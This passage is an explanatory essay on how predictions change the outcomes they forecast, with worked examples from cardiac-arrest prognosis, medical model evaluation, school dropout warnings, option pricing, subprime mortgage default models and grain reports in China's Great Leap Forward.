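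These methods can do harm, and they are not always possible. A school that holds back help to test its warnings may let some pupils drop out. King and Mertens point out that people often have to act on predictions before anyone could run a proper study. When the whole country hears a forecast, there is no comparison group. An institution can sometimes reduce the harm by introducing a system in one district at a time, in random order, and comparing the earlier districts with the later ones. That works only while some districts are still waiting, so the institution has to plan the comparison before everyone has the system.

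### When influence is the purpose

Many people who make predictions would deny that influencing the outcome is a fault. Perdomo calls it "a feature, not a bug", since people predict disease to cure it and poverty to relieve it. A health forecast that changed nothing would be a waste of money. On this view, the argument about losing track of reality is an objection to the normal use of prediction.

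The reply is correct about influence in general, and the premises also describe plenty of harmless activity as long as independent checks remain. But wanting to influence the outcome makes those checks more necessary. A hospital that arranges nursing visits for the patients it expects back within a month has to know how many of them would have returned without the visits, and it can find that out only through a comparison.

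King and Mertens add that when everyone involved understands a "prediction" as a way of bringing about what it predicts, it is a step in a plan rather than a prediction. The people responsible can then be asked to defend the plan, and can't answer that they were only forecasting. A police department that sends patrols to prevent burglaries should hope that its burglary forecasts turn out wrong. If it rewards its analysts when the forecasts come true, it is rewarding them for burglaries that its patrols failed to prevent.

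## Predicting death after cardiac arrest

In intensive care, a forecast that a patient won't recover can lead doctors to stop the treatment keeping them alive. The patient then dies, so the forecast appears correct whether or not they would have recovered with continued treatment.

A cardiac arrest cuts off the brain's oxygen. Even if paramedics restart the heart, the patient often stays in a coma and needs a ventilator. Most patients who recover well wake within three or four days. If a patient hasn't woken by then, doctors look for signs of severe brain damage. They check whether the pupils react to light and whether the patient blinks when something touches the eye. They record the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG) and test whether a pulse to a nerve in the arm produces a response in the cortex. They also scan the brain and measure a protein that damaged nerve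 cells release into the blood. If the results are bad, doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support. Most deaths after resuscitation follow such a decision, as Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) note in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*.

In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) imagine a 62-year-old named Hans whose doctors and family make this decision. Mertens and colleagues think the decision can be highly reasonable, but point out that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

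Suppose a hospital has 100 comatose patients. Its doctors judge 40 of them hopeless, but 8 of the 40 would recover with continued care. The other 60 all stay on life support, and 30 of them recover.

| | If care continues for all 100 | If doctors withdraw care from the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged hopeless, recover | 8 | 0 |
| Judged hopeless, do not recover | 32 | 40 |
| Others who recover | 30 | 30 |
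| "Hopeless" judgements that look correct | 80% | 100% |
| Share of recovering patients judged hopeless | 8 of 38 (21%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |

The last row shows the false-positive rate, which researchers use to decide whether a test is safe to act on. The true rate is 21%, but the hospital records 0%. Doctors who chose the 40 patients at random would also record 0%, because all 40 would die.

The error can also spread to other hospitals. Doctors learn to judge these patients partly from what happened to earlier ones. Elmer and colleagues argue that each death after withdrawal reinforces the belief that such patients have no chance. Researchers who use the same records to evaluate a test can then build that belief into medical guidelines.

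### What would have happened with treatment

A hold-out group would show how often the doctors are wrong. But it would mean choosing patients at random from those they think hopeless and keeping them on ventilators for the comparison, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

One substitute is expert opinion. Elmer and colleagues studied 2,391 comatose patients at a centre in Pittsburgh, of whom 620 woke and left hospital alive. Another 1,431 died, and it is unknown whether more treatment could have saved them. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these because they expected severe brain damage, and the other 564 died of organ failure or a further arrest. If all 1,431 could have recovered, the recovery rate would have been 86% instead of 26%. The higher figure is implausible, but a range that wide is little use for judging a test.

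The researchers therefore asked 38 specialists to review the deaths in groups of three or four, using the original scans and EEGs. Each specialist estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases, at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more, which doesn't mean that 64% of the patients would have recovered. The median estimate was below 1%, and all the reviewers put the chance at 10% or more in only 18 cases.

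These specialists knew that the patients had died, and had learned their trade from the same kind of record. The researchers partly checked their judgement by mixing in 30 patients who had recovered and hiding how their cases ended. The specialists recognised these patients well, and the most pessimistic estimate for any of the 30 was still in the range of 25% to 50%. But patients who recovered may have been the easy ones to recognise.

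A different kind of evidence comes from South Korea and parts of Italy, where doctors rarely withdraw life support. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) began with 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly because they expected the brain to recover poorly. The researchers looked for a similar Korean or Italian patient for each one, matching them on factors such as age, the length of the arrest and the number of bad signs.

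For patients with at least two bad signs, the doctors' pessimism was justified. None of the 133 matched Korean patients and none of the 69 Italian ones could live independently six months later. Twenty of the Korean patients and 17 of the Italian ones survived, but all had severe disabilities. With no recoveries among 133 patients, the recovery rate for patients like these is unlikely to be above about 3%.

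But 194 of the 497 patients, or 39%, had only one bad sign or none on record. When Lagebrant and colleagues compared all the patients they could match, whatever their number of signs, 18% of the Korean patients and 26% of the Italian ones regained independence, but at most one of the 298 trial patients matched with Koreans did. Many trial patients had no match, so the researchers also weighted the results to represent the whole group. They estimated that up to 18% of the 194 patients with an uncertain prognosis might have recovered with continued treatment. That is up to about 35 people, or 7% of the 497, compared with 20% in the invented hospital.

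Even 35 may be too high an estimate. Most of the trial patients had arrests caused by heart disease, while the Korean and Italian studies included arrests from all causes. Doctors may also have had good reasons for pessimism that nobody wrote down. And when Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients from the whole trials, including those who stayed on life support, just under a third did well in both groups. That similarity doesn't refute the estimate, though, because 35 lost recoveries among the trials' 2,768 eligible patients would have lowered the overall recovery rate by little more than one percentage point, which a comparison between countries could easily miss.

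The newest study, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026), followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days. Their doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had at most moderate disability. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well had absent eye reflexes, and 2 of 19 had one of the worst EEG patterns. By the end of the second week, 1 of 33 had absent reflexes and none of 20 had such an EEG.

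One patient had both signs in the first week and still did well. In the second week, 16 patients had two or more signs, and none of them had a good outcome. With only 16 patients, a true recovery rate of up to about 20% could still produce this. But the result fits the Korean and Italian studies, in which no recommended pair of signs wrongly predicted a poor outcome, according to Goetze and colleagues.

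The German study left out 39 patients from whom doctors had withdrawn life support early. Their test results were as bad as those of patients who did poorly with full treatment, or worse, so probably few could have recovered. One exception was a 36-year-old whose risk of a poor outcome was only 20% according to the researchers' model, although other serious illnesses may explain the decision to withdraw life support.

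### Waiting for a second sign

Doctors in Europe now work from the *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025*. As *The neurological phoenix* summarises them, doctors should wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts and rule out other causes of unresponsiveness, such as sedatives and low body temperature, before predicting a poor outcome. Even then, they should predict one only if at least two of six kinds of sign point to it. The American Heart Association (2025) likewise counts absent eye reflexes as a bad sign only from 72 hours onwards.

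Relying on two signs is safer than relying on one because two tests are less likely to both be wrong about the same person. In the German patients who did well, reflexes were misleading 17% of the time in the first week and EEGs about 10% of the time. If these errors were unrelated, both tests would be misleading in about 2% of such patients. Both were misleading in 1 of 18, or nearly 6%. One patient isn't enough to show that the errors are related, but there is reason to expect it, since a sedative can dull the reflexes and suppress the EEG at once. Doctors also make fewer mistakes if they repeat the tests. Using each patient's first result instead of the last one from the first two weeks would have raised the false-positive rate for reflexes from 3% to 18%.

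The waiting period helps only if doctors observe it. In Pittsburgh, between 2010 and 2022, a quarter of the withdrawals of life support for expected brain damage happened within 37 hours of the arrest. A quarter of the patients who woke did so after 91 hours. Doctors in the two international trials waited longer, but they worked under older protocols that did not always require two signs.

A newer trial is designed to separate the prognosis from the decision to withdraw life support. Under the protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an outside doctor who doesn't know which treatment a patient received makes the prognosis and gives no advice about that decision. This removes one source of pressure, but it doesn't create a hold-out group, because the treating doctors can still act on a bad prognosis.

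Doctors have good evidence about patients with two or more bad signs, because some hospitals went on treating them. They know much less about patients with one sign or none, who are the most likely to have died because of a mistaken forecast. But doctors and families still wanted to save the people who could recover and spare the rest useless treatment. That aim also led researchers to look for hospitals where the forecasts had less influence.

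Continuing treatment to learn more would keep some patients alive in a condition that many people would not want for themselves. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that if doctors had gone on treating the 303 trial patients with at least two bad signs, about 69 would have survived, all with a poor outcome. Elmer and colleagues also point out that a family can reasonably decide to withdraw treatment even when recovery is possible, if the patient would not have accepted the likely quality of life.

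### A harmful model with a good score

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a hospital can fail to catch harmful forecasts even if it checks a model's accuracy before and after doctors start to use it. They measure accuracy by the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

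Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with incurable cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients it could help. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

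| | Model's forecast of survival | Survivors when all get radiotherapy | Survivors when only slow tumours get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow tumours | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast tumours | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Withholding treatment from the patients with fast tumours causes twenty more deaths but raises the AUC. The model already ranked these patients lower, and withholding treatment widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

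The general result covers a hospital that used to treat everybody or nobody and now treats only patients with good forecasts. If the treatment harms neither group, the change can't lower the AUC. A rise in the AUC means that some patients have lost a treatment that helped them if the hospital used to treat everybody, or that some have gained one if it used to treat nobody. The proof assumes that there are only two groups of patients and that nothing else at the hospital changes, so a real case could be harder to interpret. But in simulations with plausible treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues often found harm alongside a steady or rising AUC.

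Checking calibration would have revealed the problem here, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% of them survived. By the second theorem, if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then either it didn't change anyone's treatment or it changed treatment only where that made no difference to the outcome. Good calibration in both periods therefore means that the model was no use for deciding treatment, even though it sounds like a reason to use the model.

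The warning disappears if the hospital refits the model to its new records. The model then forecasts 20% survival for patients with fast tumours, and 20% of them survive, so the model is performatively stable. Hospitals that predict recovery from coma may never get a warning, because their models and rules of thumb often come from records that already include patients whose life support was withdrawn.

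Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, and compares their patients' outcomes. They criticise American and European drug regulators for planning to monitor mainly how well medical models predict. A hospital that judges models by predictive performance could also drop a good one, since the AUC of heart-attack forecasts falls when doctors use them to prevent the attacks.

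### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

People can act on a prediction without it having a large effect. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled pupils as low, moderate or high risk so that schools could help those most likely to drop out. If the help worked, the high-risk label would be a self-defeating prediction.

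In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils. The system ranked pupils well by their risk of not graduating on time, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of the high-risk ones. But the probabilities of graduation it gave were far too low. For instance, roughly 80% of the white pupils given about a 35% chance of graduating did so.

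An official could take that gap as proof that the warnings had helped thousands of children graduate. To test whether they had, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These pupils had almost the same predicted chance of graduating, but only those labelled high-risk were first in line for help. Any jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off is therefore likely to come from the label.

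Among 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. It may also have helped a lot, since 5 points is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation in Wisconsin and one at the 85th. The estimate covers only pupils near the cut-off, and help might work differently for those at greater risk. But even a rise of 11.6 points is far smaller than the 45-point gap between forecast and outcome for the white pupils, so most of that gap was probably ordinary forecasting error.

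The effect of a prediction therefore depends on what people do next, and has to be measured. Switching off a ventilator nearly always changes what happens to the patient, while a label on a school website changes something only if a counsellor reads it and can offer help. About two-thirds of Wisconsin's districts regularly logged in. In an earlier federal trial of such systems, which Perdomo and colleagues also describe, about half of 73 schools received one. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no measurable change in suspensions or low grades.

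Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools mainly lacked the means to help. Just five schools accounted for one-tenth of the state's dropouts, and identifying those schools didn't require individual risk scores. The researchers calculate that choosing pupils by what is known about their schools and districts would have raised graduation by at least as much as the individual scores did. The department gave schools no set instructions for acting on a score and, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), did not systematically record what help pupils received. If the warnings failed, nobody can now tell whether the help was ineffective or pupils never received it.

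## Option prices and mortgage risk models

A hospital can keep a good record with bad forecasts partly because nobody profits from proving it wrong. In a financial market, someone usually does profit, because when a trader misprices something, others can buy it from her too cheaply or sell it to her for too much. Mistaken predictions should therefore be hard to sustain. Traders in Chicago had this kind of check on their formula for pricing options, which became more accurate as they used it, until the stock market crash of 1987. American mortgage investors had a weaker check on their models of default, which became less accurate as the market grew.

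### Pricing an option

An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option is worth. Also in 1973, Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist who described the bank run, published a more general version of the theory.

Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow, and that borrowing is free. An option to buy the share tomorrow for $100 will pay either $10 or nothing. A trader can get the same result by buying half a share for $50, using $5 of her own money and $45 of borrowed money. If the share rises, her half is worth $55 and she has $10 left after repaying the loan. If it falls, her half is worth $45 and she has nothing left. The option should therefore cost $5 too, however likely the share is to rise. If someone offers her $6 for the option, she can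 sell it, buy the half share and keep $1 whatever happens, which traders call arbitrage.

The formula repeats this step over shorter and shorter intervals, with the trader adjusting her holding each time. It therefore assumes that she can trade constantly without paying commission or moving the price, borrow and lend at the same interest rate, and freely sell shares she has borrowed. It also assumes that the share price never jumps and that its volatility, the typical size of its fluctuations, stays the same. According to MacKenzie's history of financial economics, *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), such assumptions did not trouble most finance theorists because they followed Milton Friedman. He had argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions.

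### The Chicago exchange

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, just before the formula appeared in print. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) credit economists with helping to make such an exchange possible. Options and similar contracts had lost their respectability in the first half of the twentieth century, and economic theory helped restore it.

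Prices did not fit the formula at first. Black and Scholes had tested it on options that dealers sold before the exchange existed, and found that buyers consistently paid more than the formula price. In the exchange's first months, gaps of 30% to 40% were common. In the exchange's transaction records for 1976 to 1978, which the economist Mark Rubinstein analysed, the typical gap was about 2%.

A much better fit would have been hard to measure. In one case in Rubinstein's records, the same option on Polaroid shares sold for $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price stayed at $37.50. The highest price was nearly 8% above the lowest, so Rubinstein had to work with averages. He also left out trades near the start and end of each day, when prices often reflected old orders or traders' deposit requirements. Volatility can't be observed directly, so there was no single correct formula price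 to compare with the market price.

MacKenzie and Millo argue that the formula succeeded by helping to create the pattern it described, rather than by discovering an existing one. Black sold sheets of formula prices, which traders carried on to the exchange floor and used for arbitrage. They bought options priced below the sheet and sold those priced above it, which pushed prices towards the formula's. Over the same years, trading became cheaper and easier, so the formula's assumption that trading cost nothing came closer to the truth.

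### Four kinds of performativity

MacKenzie uses this history to separate several claims that economists and sociologists had run together:

- **Generic performativity:** people in the economy use a theory, model or set of data from economics.
- **Effective performativity:** their use of it makes a difference to what happens.
- **Barnesian performativity:** their use of it makes the economy more like the model. MacKenzie named this kind after the sociologist Barry Barnes.
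- **Counterperformativity:** their use of it makes the economy less like the model.

The last two resemble self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions, but MacKenzie avoids Merton's word "prophecy" because it suggests that everything depends on belief. A trader who buys options selling for less than the sheet's values moves prices towards the formula even if she thinks the theory is nonsense or has never heard of it.

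Merton's word also suggests that almost any belief could have come true. MacKenzie denies this for option prices. Suppose Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave twice the right price, and everyone had adopted it. In the example above, the option would have sold for $10, and anyone who noticed the error could have sold it, spent $5 on copying it with shares and a loan, and kept the other $5. Merton's bank had no such check, because nobody could make money by betting against the panic.

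The sociologist Kieran Healy (2006) warns that the word "perform" can also be used too weakly. Unlike Halley's comet, an options exchange exists only because people act in certain ways, so in a weak sense people "perform" every market. Healy thinks this is true but uninteresting. The interesting claim is stronger than this, but weaker than the idea that an authoritative economist could make any formula true. It is that a formula can cause prices to change, which happens only if somebody trades on it.

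### October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%. Futures on the broader S&P 500 index, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date, fell 29%. If the index's volatility had been constant at 20% a year, a typical figure, the 29% fall would have been about 27 times the standard daily movement, which is practically impossible under the formula.

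Option theory may have contributed to the crash through portfolio insurance. Large investors who wanted protection against falling prices used the theory to copy an option to sell, which meant selling index futures as the market fell. One investor can do this without affecting the price, as the theory assumes. When many do it together, their sales push the price down, which forces them all to sell more. MacKenzie (2006) treats this as a possible case of counterperformativity. It is hard to establish that portfolio insurance made the crash worse, since share prices also collapsed in countries where few investors used it.

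The crash changed option prices for good. Traders can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that an option's market price implies. If the formula is right, all options on the same index with the same expiry date should give the same volatility. Since 1987, options that pay out only after a large fall have given higher volatilities than the rest, a pattern that traders call the skew. The gap between market prices and the formula's prices now varies from option to option, so a single percentage like the 2% for the 1970s can't describe it.

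Differences of a few percentage points in volatility are ordinary, and they can change an option's price a lot. Suppose an index is at 100, interest rates are zero, and an option gives the right to sell the index at 90 in three months. With a volatility of 15%, the formula gives a price of about $0.26. If traders price the option as though volatility were 20%, it costs $0.71, nearly three times as much.

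### Did the market just become more efficient?

The improvement before 1987 has a simpler explanation. Trading costs fell after American regulators abolished fixed commissions on share trades in 1975, and more people were competing to exploit mispriced options. On this view, prices moved towards the formula because it was roughly right, and would have done so even if no trader in Chicago had used it. There is some historical support for this in Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh's (2006) study of options and similar contracts in Johannesburg in the early twentieth century, which concluded that investors already had an intuitive grasp of what determines the prices of such contracts.

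This explanation is hard to reconcile with prices after the 1987 crash. Trading was no harder than it had been in 1976, but prices fitted the formula worse. If a close fit was evidence of efficiency, the market must have become less efficient and stayed that way for decades. More plausibly, the formula had always left out the risk of a sudden crash. If so, traders whose prices fitted it closely before 1987 had been selling crash protection too cheaply, and the formula on their sheets is an obvious reason why they all made the same mistake.

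However, traders might have underpriced the risk even without the formula, because few of them in 1980 had lived through a crash like that of 1929. A comparison with a similar exchange whose traders didn't have the formula could settle the question, but no such exchange existed. The two explanations also overlap, because finding mispriced options with a formula is one way a market becomes efficient. MacKenzie accepts that certainty is unlikely. The evidence makes it probable that the formula moved prices closer to its predictions, but it doesn't show how much of the improved fit was due to the formula and how much to cheaper trading.

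### Two borrowers with the same score

The mortgage models failed in the opposite way. From the late 1990s, American lenders sold a growing share of their subprime mortgages, loans to people with weak credit records. Other firms pooled the loans and sold investors the right to the repayments, a process called securitisation. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue that this change made the statistical models of default inaccurate.

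Their explanation depends on two kinds of information. Hard information is easy to document and pass on, such as a borrower's credit score or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the house's price). Soft information is what a loan officer learns by asking questions. A University of Michigan summary of the research gives the examples of how secure the borrower's job is and whether large expenses are coming. An investor who buys thousands of loans can check the scores but not the loan officer's impressions.

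Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and want the same loan. Eighty have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, and 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 50% chance. A lender that will keep the loans has good reason to interview everyone and turn the 20 away. Four of its 80 borrowers default, or 5%. A lender that will sell the loans gets the same price for every loan, so it saves the cost of the interviews and lends to all 100. Fourteen default, but a model fitted to the first lender's records still forecasts 5% for anyone with that score.

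Investors can't fix this by paying more for carefully chosen loans, because they can't tell which loans were carefully chosen. If they paid as though every lender held interviews, a lender could skip them and collect the higher price anyway. Investors who understand this will pay less for all loans, and then lenders have no reason to hold interviews.

### Testing the default models

Rajan and colleagues had data on about 2.9 million securitised subprime loans for house purchases, issued between 1997 and 2006. In that period the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

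Interest rates on loans came to depend more on hard information, as would be expected if lenders had stopped using soft information. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006. Interest rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, especially when the score was low. This counts against the idea that cheap money had simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, because lenders who knew which borrowers were riskier would have charged them more, and the rates would have spread out.

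The main test was of the forecasts. Rajan and colleagues fitted a standard default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of them. It used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had documented their income. They then used it to forecast how many later borrowers would default within two years:

| Year of loan | Forecast defaults | Actual defaults | Error (percentage points) |
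|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

By 2006 more than four times as many borrowers were defaulting as the model forecast. Their average credit score had risen from 603 in 2000 to 636 in 2006, which made them look safer. The errors were largest for people with low scores and loans that were large relative to the house price, for whom an interview would have been most useful.

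Other checks also fit the explanation. When Rajan and colleagues used the earliest loans to forecast defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before most lenders had changed their habits, the average error was under one percentage point and could have been chance. Even when they refitted the model every year with all the data up to then, its forecasts for 2006 loans were off by 20.1 points for borrowers who had not documented their income, but by only 9.8 points for those who had. Pay slips and tax returns record some of the information a loan officer would otherwise have had to find out.

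### Falling house prices and other suspects

Falling house prices are the obvious alternative explanation for the model's errors. A borrower who can't keep up with payments can usually sell a house that has gained value, but not one worth less than the loan. Rajan and colleagues therefore gave the model an unfair advantage by adding data on future house prices, namely how prices in each state changed over the two years after each loan. With yearly refitting, this cut the error from 8.3 points to 4.9 for loans from 2005, and from 15.1 to 6.1 for loans from 2006. Falling prices thus account for more than half of the 2006 error. They can't explain the errors for loans from 2001 to 2004, because national prices were still rising when those loans went bad.

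Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, raise a more serious difficulty. They studied mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016 and found that default models, including machine-learning ones, also did badly after 2008, when private firms had almost stopped securitising mortgages. They think such models are unstable in any period because the link between a borrower's score and what later happens to their income or house keeps changing. This shows that models can fail without any loss of soft information. That loss could still have been a cause of the earlier failure, though, and the finding doesn't explain the difference between documented and undocumented loans.

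The data of Rajan and colleagues also cover only loans that lenders sold, so they can't show whether the loans that lenders kept did better. Elul (2015) made that comparison in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*. Among borrowers with good credit, privately securitised loans did worse than similar unsecuritised loans, and those with adjustable interest rates fell into arrears at a 30% higher rate. But in his baseline estimates for subprime loans, the securitised ones defaulted less often. They should have defaulted more often if lenders had screened the loans they kept and neglected the ones they sold. Lenders who sold most of their loans may have stopped interviewing applicants altogether. That would make the two groups perform alike, but it wouldn't explain why the sold loans did better.

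Soft information therefore probably explains part of the error in the default models, and a larger part for loans made before 2005 than for loans made just before house prices crashed.

### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues describe their result as an example of the Lucas critique. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship found under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. His targets included models of inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, firms and workers come to expect it, and the extra jobs disappear.

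An announcement alone can have this effect. In 2012 investors feared that Spain and Italy might default or leave the euro, so they demanded higher interest, which made the debts harder to pay. That July the head of the European Central Bank promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. Borrowing costs fell, even though the bank never bought any bonds under the rescue programme it then set up. A model fitted to the months before the promise would not have predicted this fall.

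Rajan and colleagues warn that fitting a model to a longer history may make its forecasts worse, by mixing periods in which the same score meant different things. But Kiefer and Mayock found that traditional models became more stable when their data covered both good and bad times, though a machine-learning model hardly improved. Training on data from varied conditions can prepare a model for the return of those conditions, but not for a change in behaviour that has never happened before.

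The Lucas critique is broader than performative prediction, because the change in behaviour need not come from a forecast. In the theory of Rajan and colleagues, lenders stop asking questions about borrowers because they can sell the loans, and investors know this. Default models mattered to the extent that investors used them to decide what to buy and rating agencies used them to rate its safety. Where they did, forecasts of few defaults helped lenders fund loans that went on to default in large numbers, which is counterperformativity in MacKenzie's sense.

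### How the failures came to light

For about a decade the option formula gave traders a common standard. Two people who disagreed about an option's price could trace the disagreement to their estimates of volatility. They still can, because traders continue to quote prices in terms of the volatility the formula implies, even though they know the formula is wrong. The formula failed in one day in 1987, and anyone with a list of option prices could then see the skew in implied volatility.

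The error in the mortgage model grew for years while the default figures seemed to be improving. Between the loans of 2001 and those of 2003, the actual default rate fell from 16.0% to 11.9%. The forecast rate fell faster, so the model was getting worse, but only someone who compared the two rates would have noticed. Most investors found out in 2007. An index linked to the safest-rated subprime securities lost about 45% of its value in the eight months from July, and in November the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its forecast of defaults on undocumented loans by about 60%.

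By then nobody could recover the missing information. Some sellers had also lied. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found false statements about the borrower's stake in the house in 7% to 14% of loans, and these loans defaulted at a 70% higher rate than similar ones. Researchers could detect those lies years later by comparing the sellers' statements with other records, but they could not recover what a loan officer would have learned in an interview that was never held. The lies also explain much less of the error than the missing information does. If 14% of loans default at 1.7 times the normal rate, total defaults rise by only about a tenth, while defaults on the 2006 loans were more than four times the forecast.

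Option traders wanted to make money, so they dropped the formula's assumption of constant volatility when it became expensive. Investors in portfolio insurance still wanted to limit their losses after the product failed. Mortgage investors still wanted borrowers to repay, but lenders had less reason to care once someone else bore the loss. Even lenders that said they chose borrowers carefully were paid for the number of loans they made. This goal displacement did not require anyone to be confused about the facts, because the contract rewarded lenders for something other than repayment.

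The rating agencies' stated goal was to measure risk, but their record is harder to interpret. The safest securities in each pool were protected by a cushion of other investors who would take the first losses. For loans made in 2005 and 2006, Rajan and colleagues found almost no relationship between the size of this cushion and how much the default model had underestimated a pool's losses. They conclude that the agencies either didn't know lending had changed or chose to overlook it. American rules now require firms that securitise mortgages to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, but exempt many loans that meet set standards.

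## Harvest reports in China's Great Leap Forward

Between 1958 and 1961 the Chinese government acted on forecasts of record harvests while the real harvests shrank. Mortgage investors discovered their mistake when borrowers stopped paying, but China's leaders took about two years to change course, and by then many millions of people had starved.

The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China rapidly. In November 1957 he declared that the country would overtake Britain within fifteen years. Grain fed the new factory workers and paid for foreign machinery, so the plan needed much bigger harvests. The leadership expected to get them by merging small farms into huge collectives. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) calls this belief a false premise of Soviet economic doctrine, though it seemed plausible at the time because output had grown as collectivisation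 advanced between 1953 and 1957.

### Record yields

Before the harvest, officials already had good reason to confirm the forecast. In early 1958 Mao made Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, confess to being too cautious. Several cautious provincial leaders lost their posts, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast, rose to the Politburo, the party's top body.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes the competition that followed. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. People called such records "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. By late September, the wheat record was 64 tonnes per hectare, and officials in Guangdong had claimed about 450 tonnes per hectare for rice. The true national average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare.

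The provincial totals were less absurd but still far too high. The 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list reported a total of about 417 million tonnes for 1958, but according to later figures they grew about 186 million. Shandong reported four times its real harvest. Even Jilin, whose report was the most accurate, overstated its harvest by 13%.

Leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were exaggerated. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture adjusted for this and told Mao that the national harvest was about 425 million tonnes, and certainly no less than 375 million. The later official figure is 200 million.

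### A levy on a report

The state had been the only legal buyer of grain since 1953. From 1955 it based each area's compulsory sales on normal yields in earlier years, but in 1958 it switched to the estimated output of the coming harvest. A higher forecast therefore meant that an area had to sell more grain to the state.

Suppose a village grows 100 units of grain but reports 180, and the state takes 30% of the reported amount. The state takes 54 units and leaves the village 46. An honest report would have left it 70. If the next crop is 15% smaller and the village reports 180 again, it keeps only 31 of its 85 units. An honest report would have left it 59.5, so the false report causes most of the shortage.

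The real levy didn't follow the reports this closely. Thirty per cent of the harvest that the 22 provinces reported in 1958 would have been two-thirds of what they actually grew. *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* (Bernstein 1984) gives the later official figures for harvests and for the share the state took before it sold some of the grain back to villages. The trade figures come from Fan and colleagues.

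| Year | Harvest (million tonnes) | Share taken by the state | Net grain exports (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 28% | 1.9 |
| 1958 | 200 | 31% | 2.7 |
| 1959 | 170 | 45% | 4.2 |
| 1960 | 143.5 | 39% | 2.7 |
| 1961 | 147.5 | 29% | −4.5 (imports) |

The government based other decisions on the same figures. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with the surplus, and Mao proposed resting some of the land. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. About 41 million people had already left farm work between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel. Villagers ate free meals in communal kitchens. Survivors told researchers that the kitchens served large helpings until the food suddenly ran out. Exports peaked in 1959, when the harvest had already fallen by 15%.

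### The Lushan meeting

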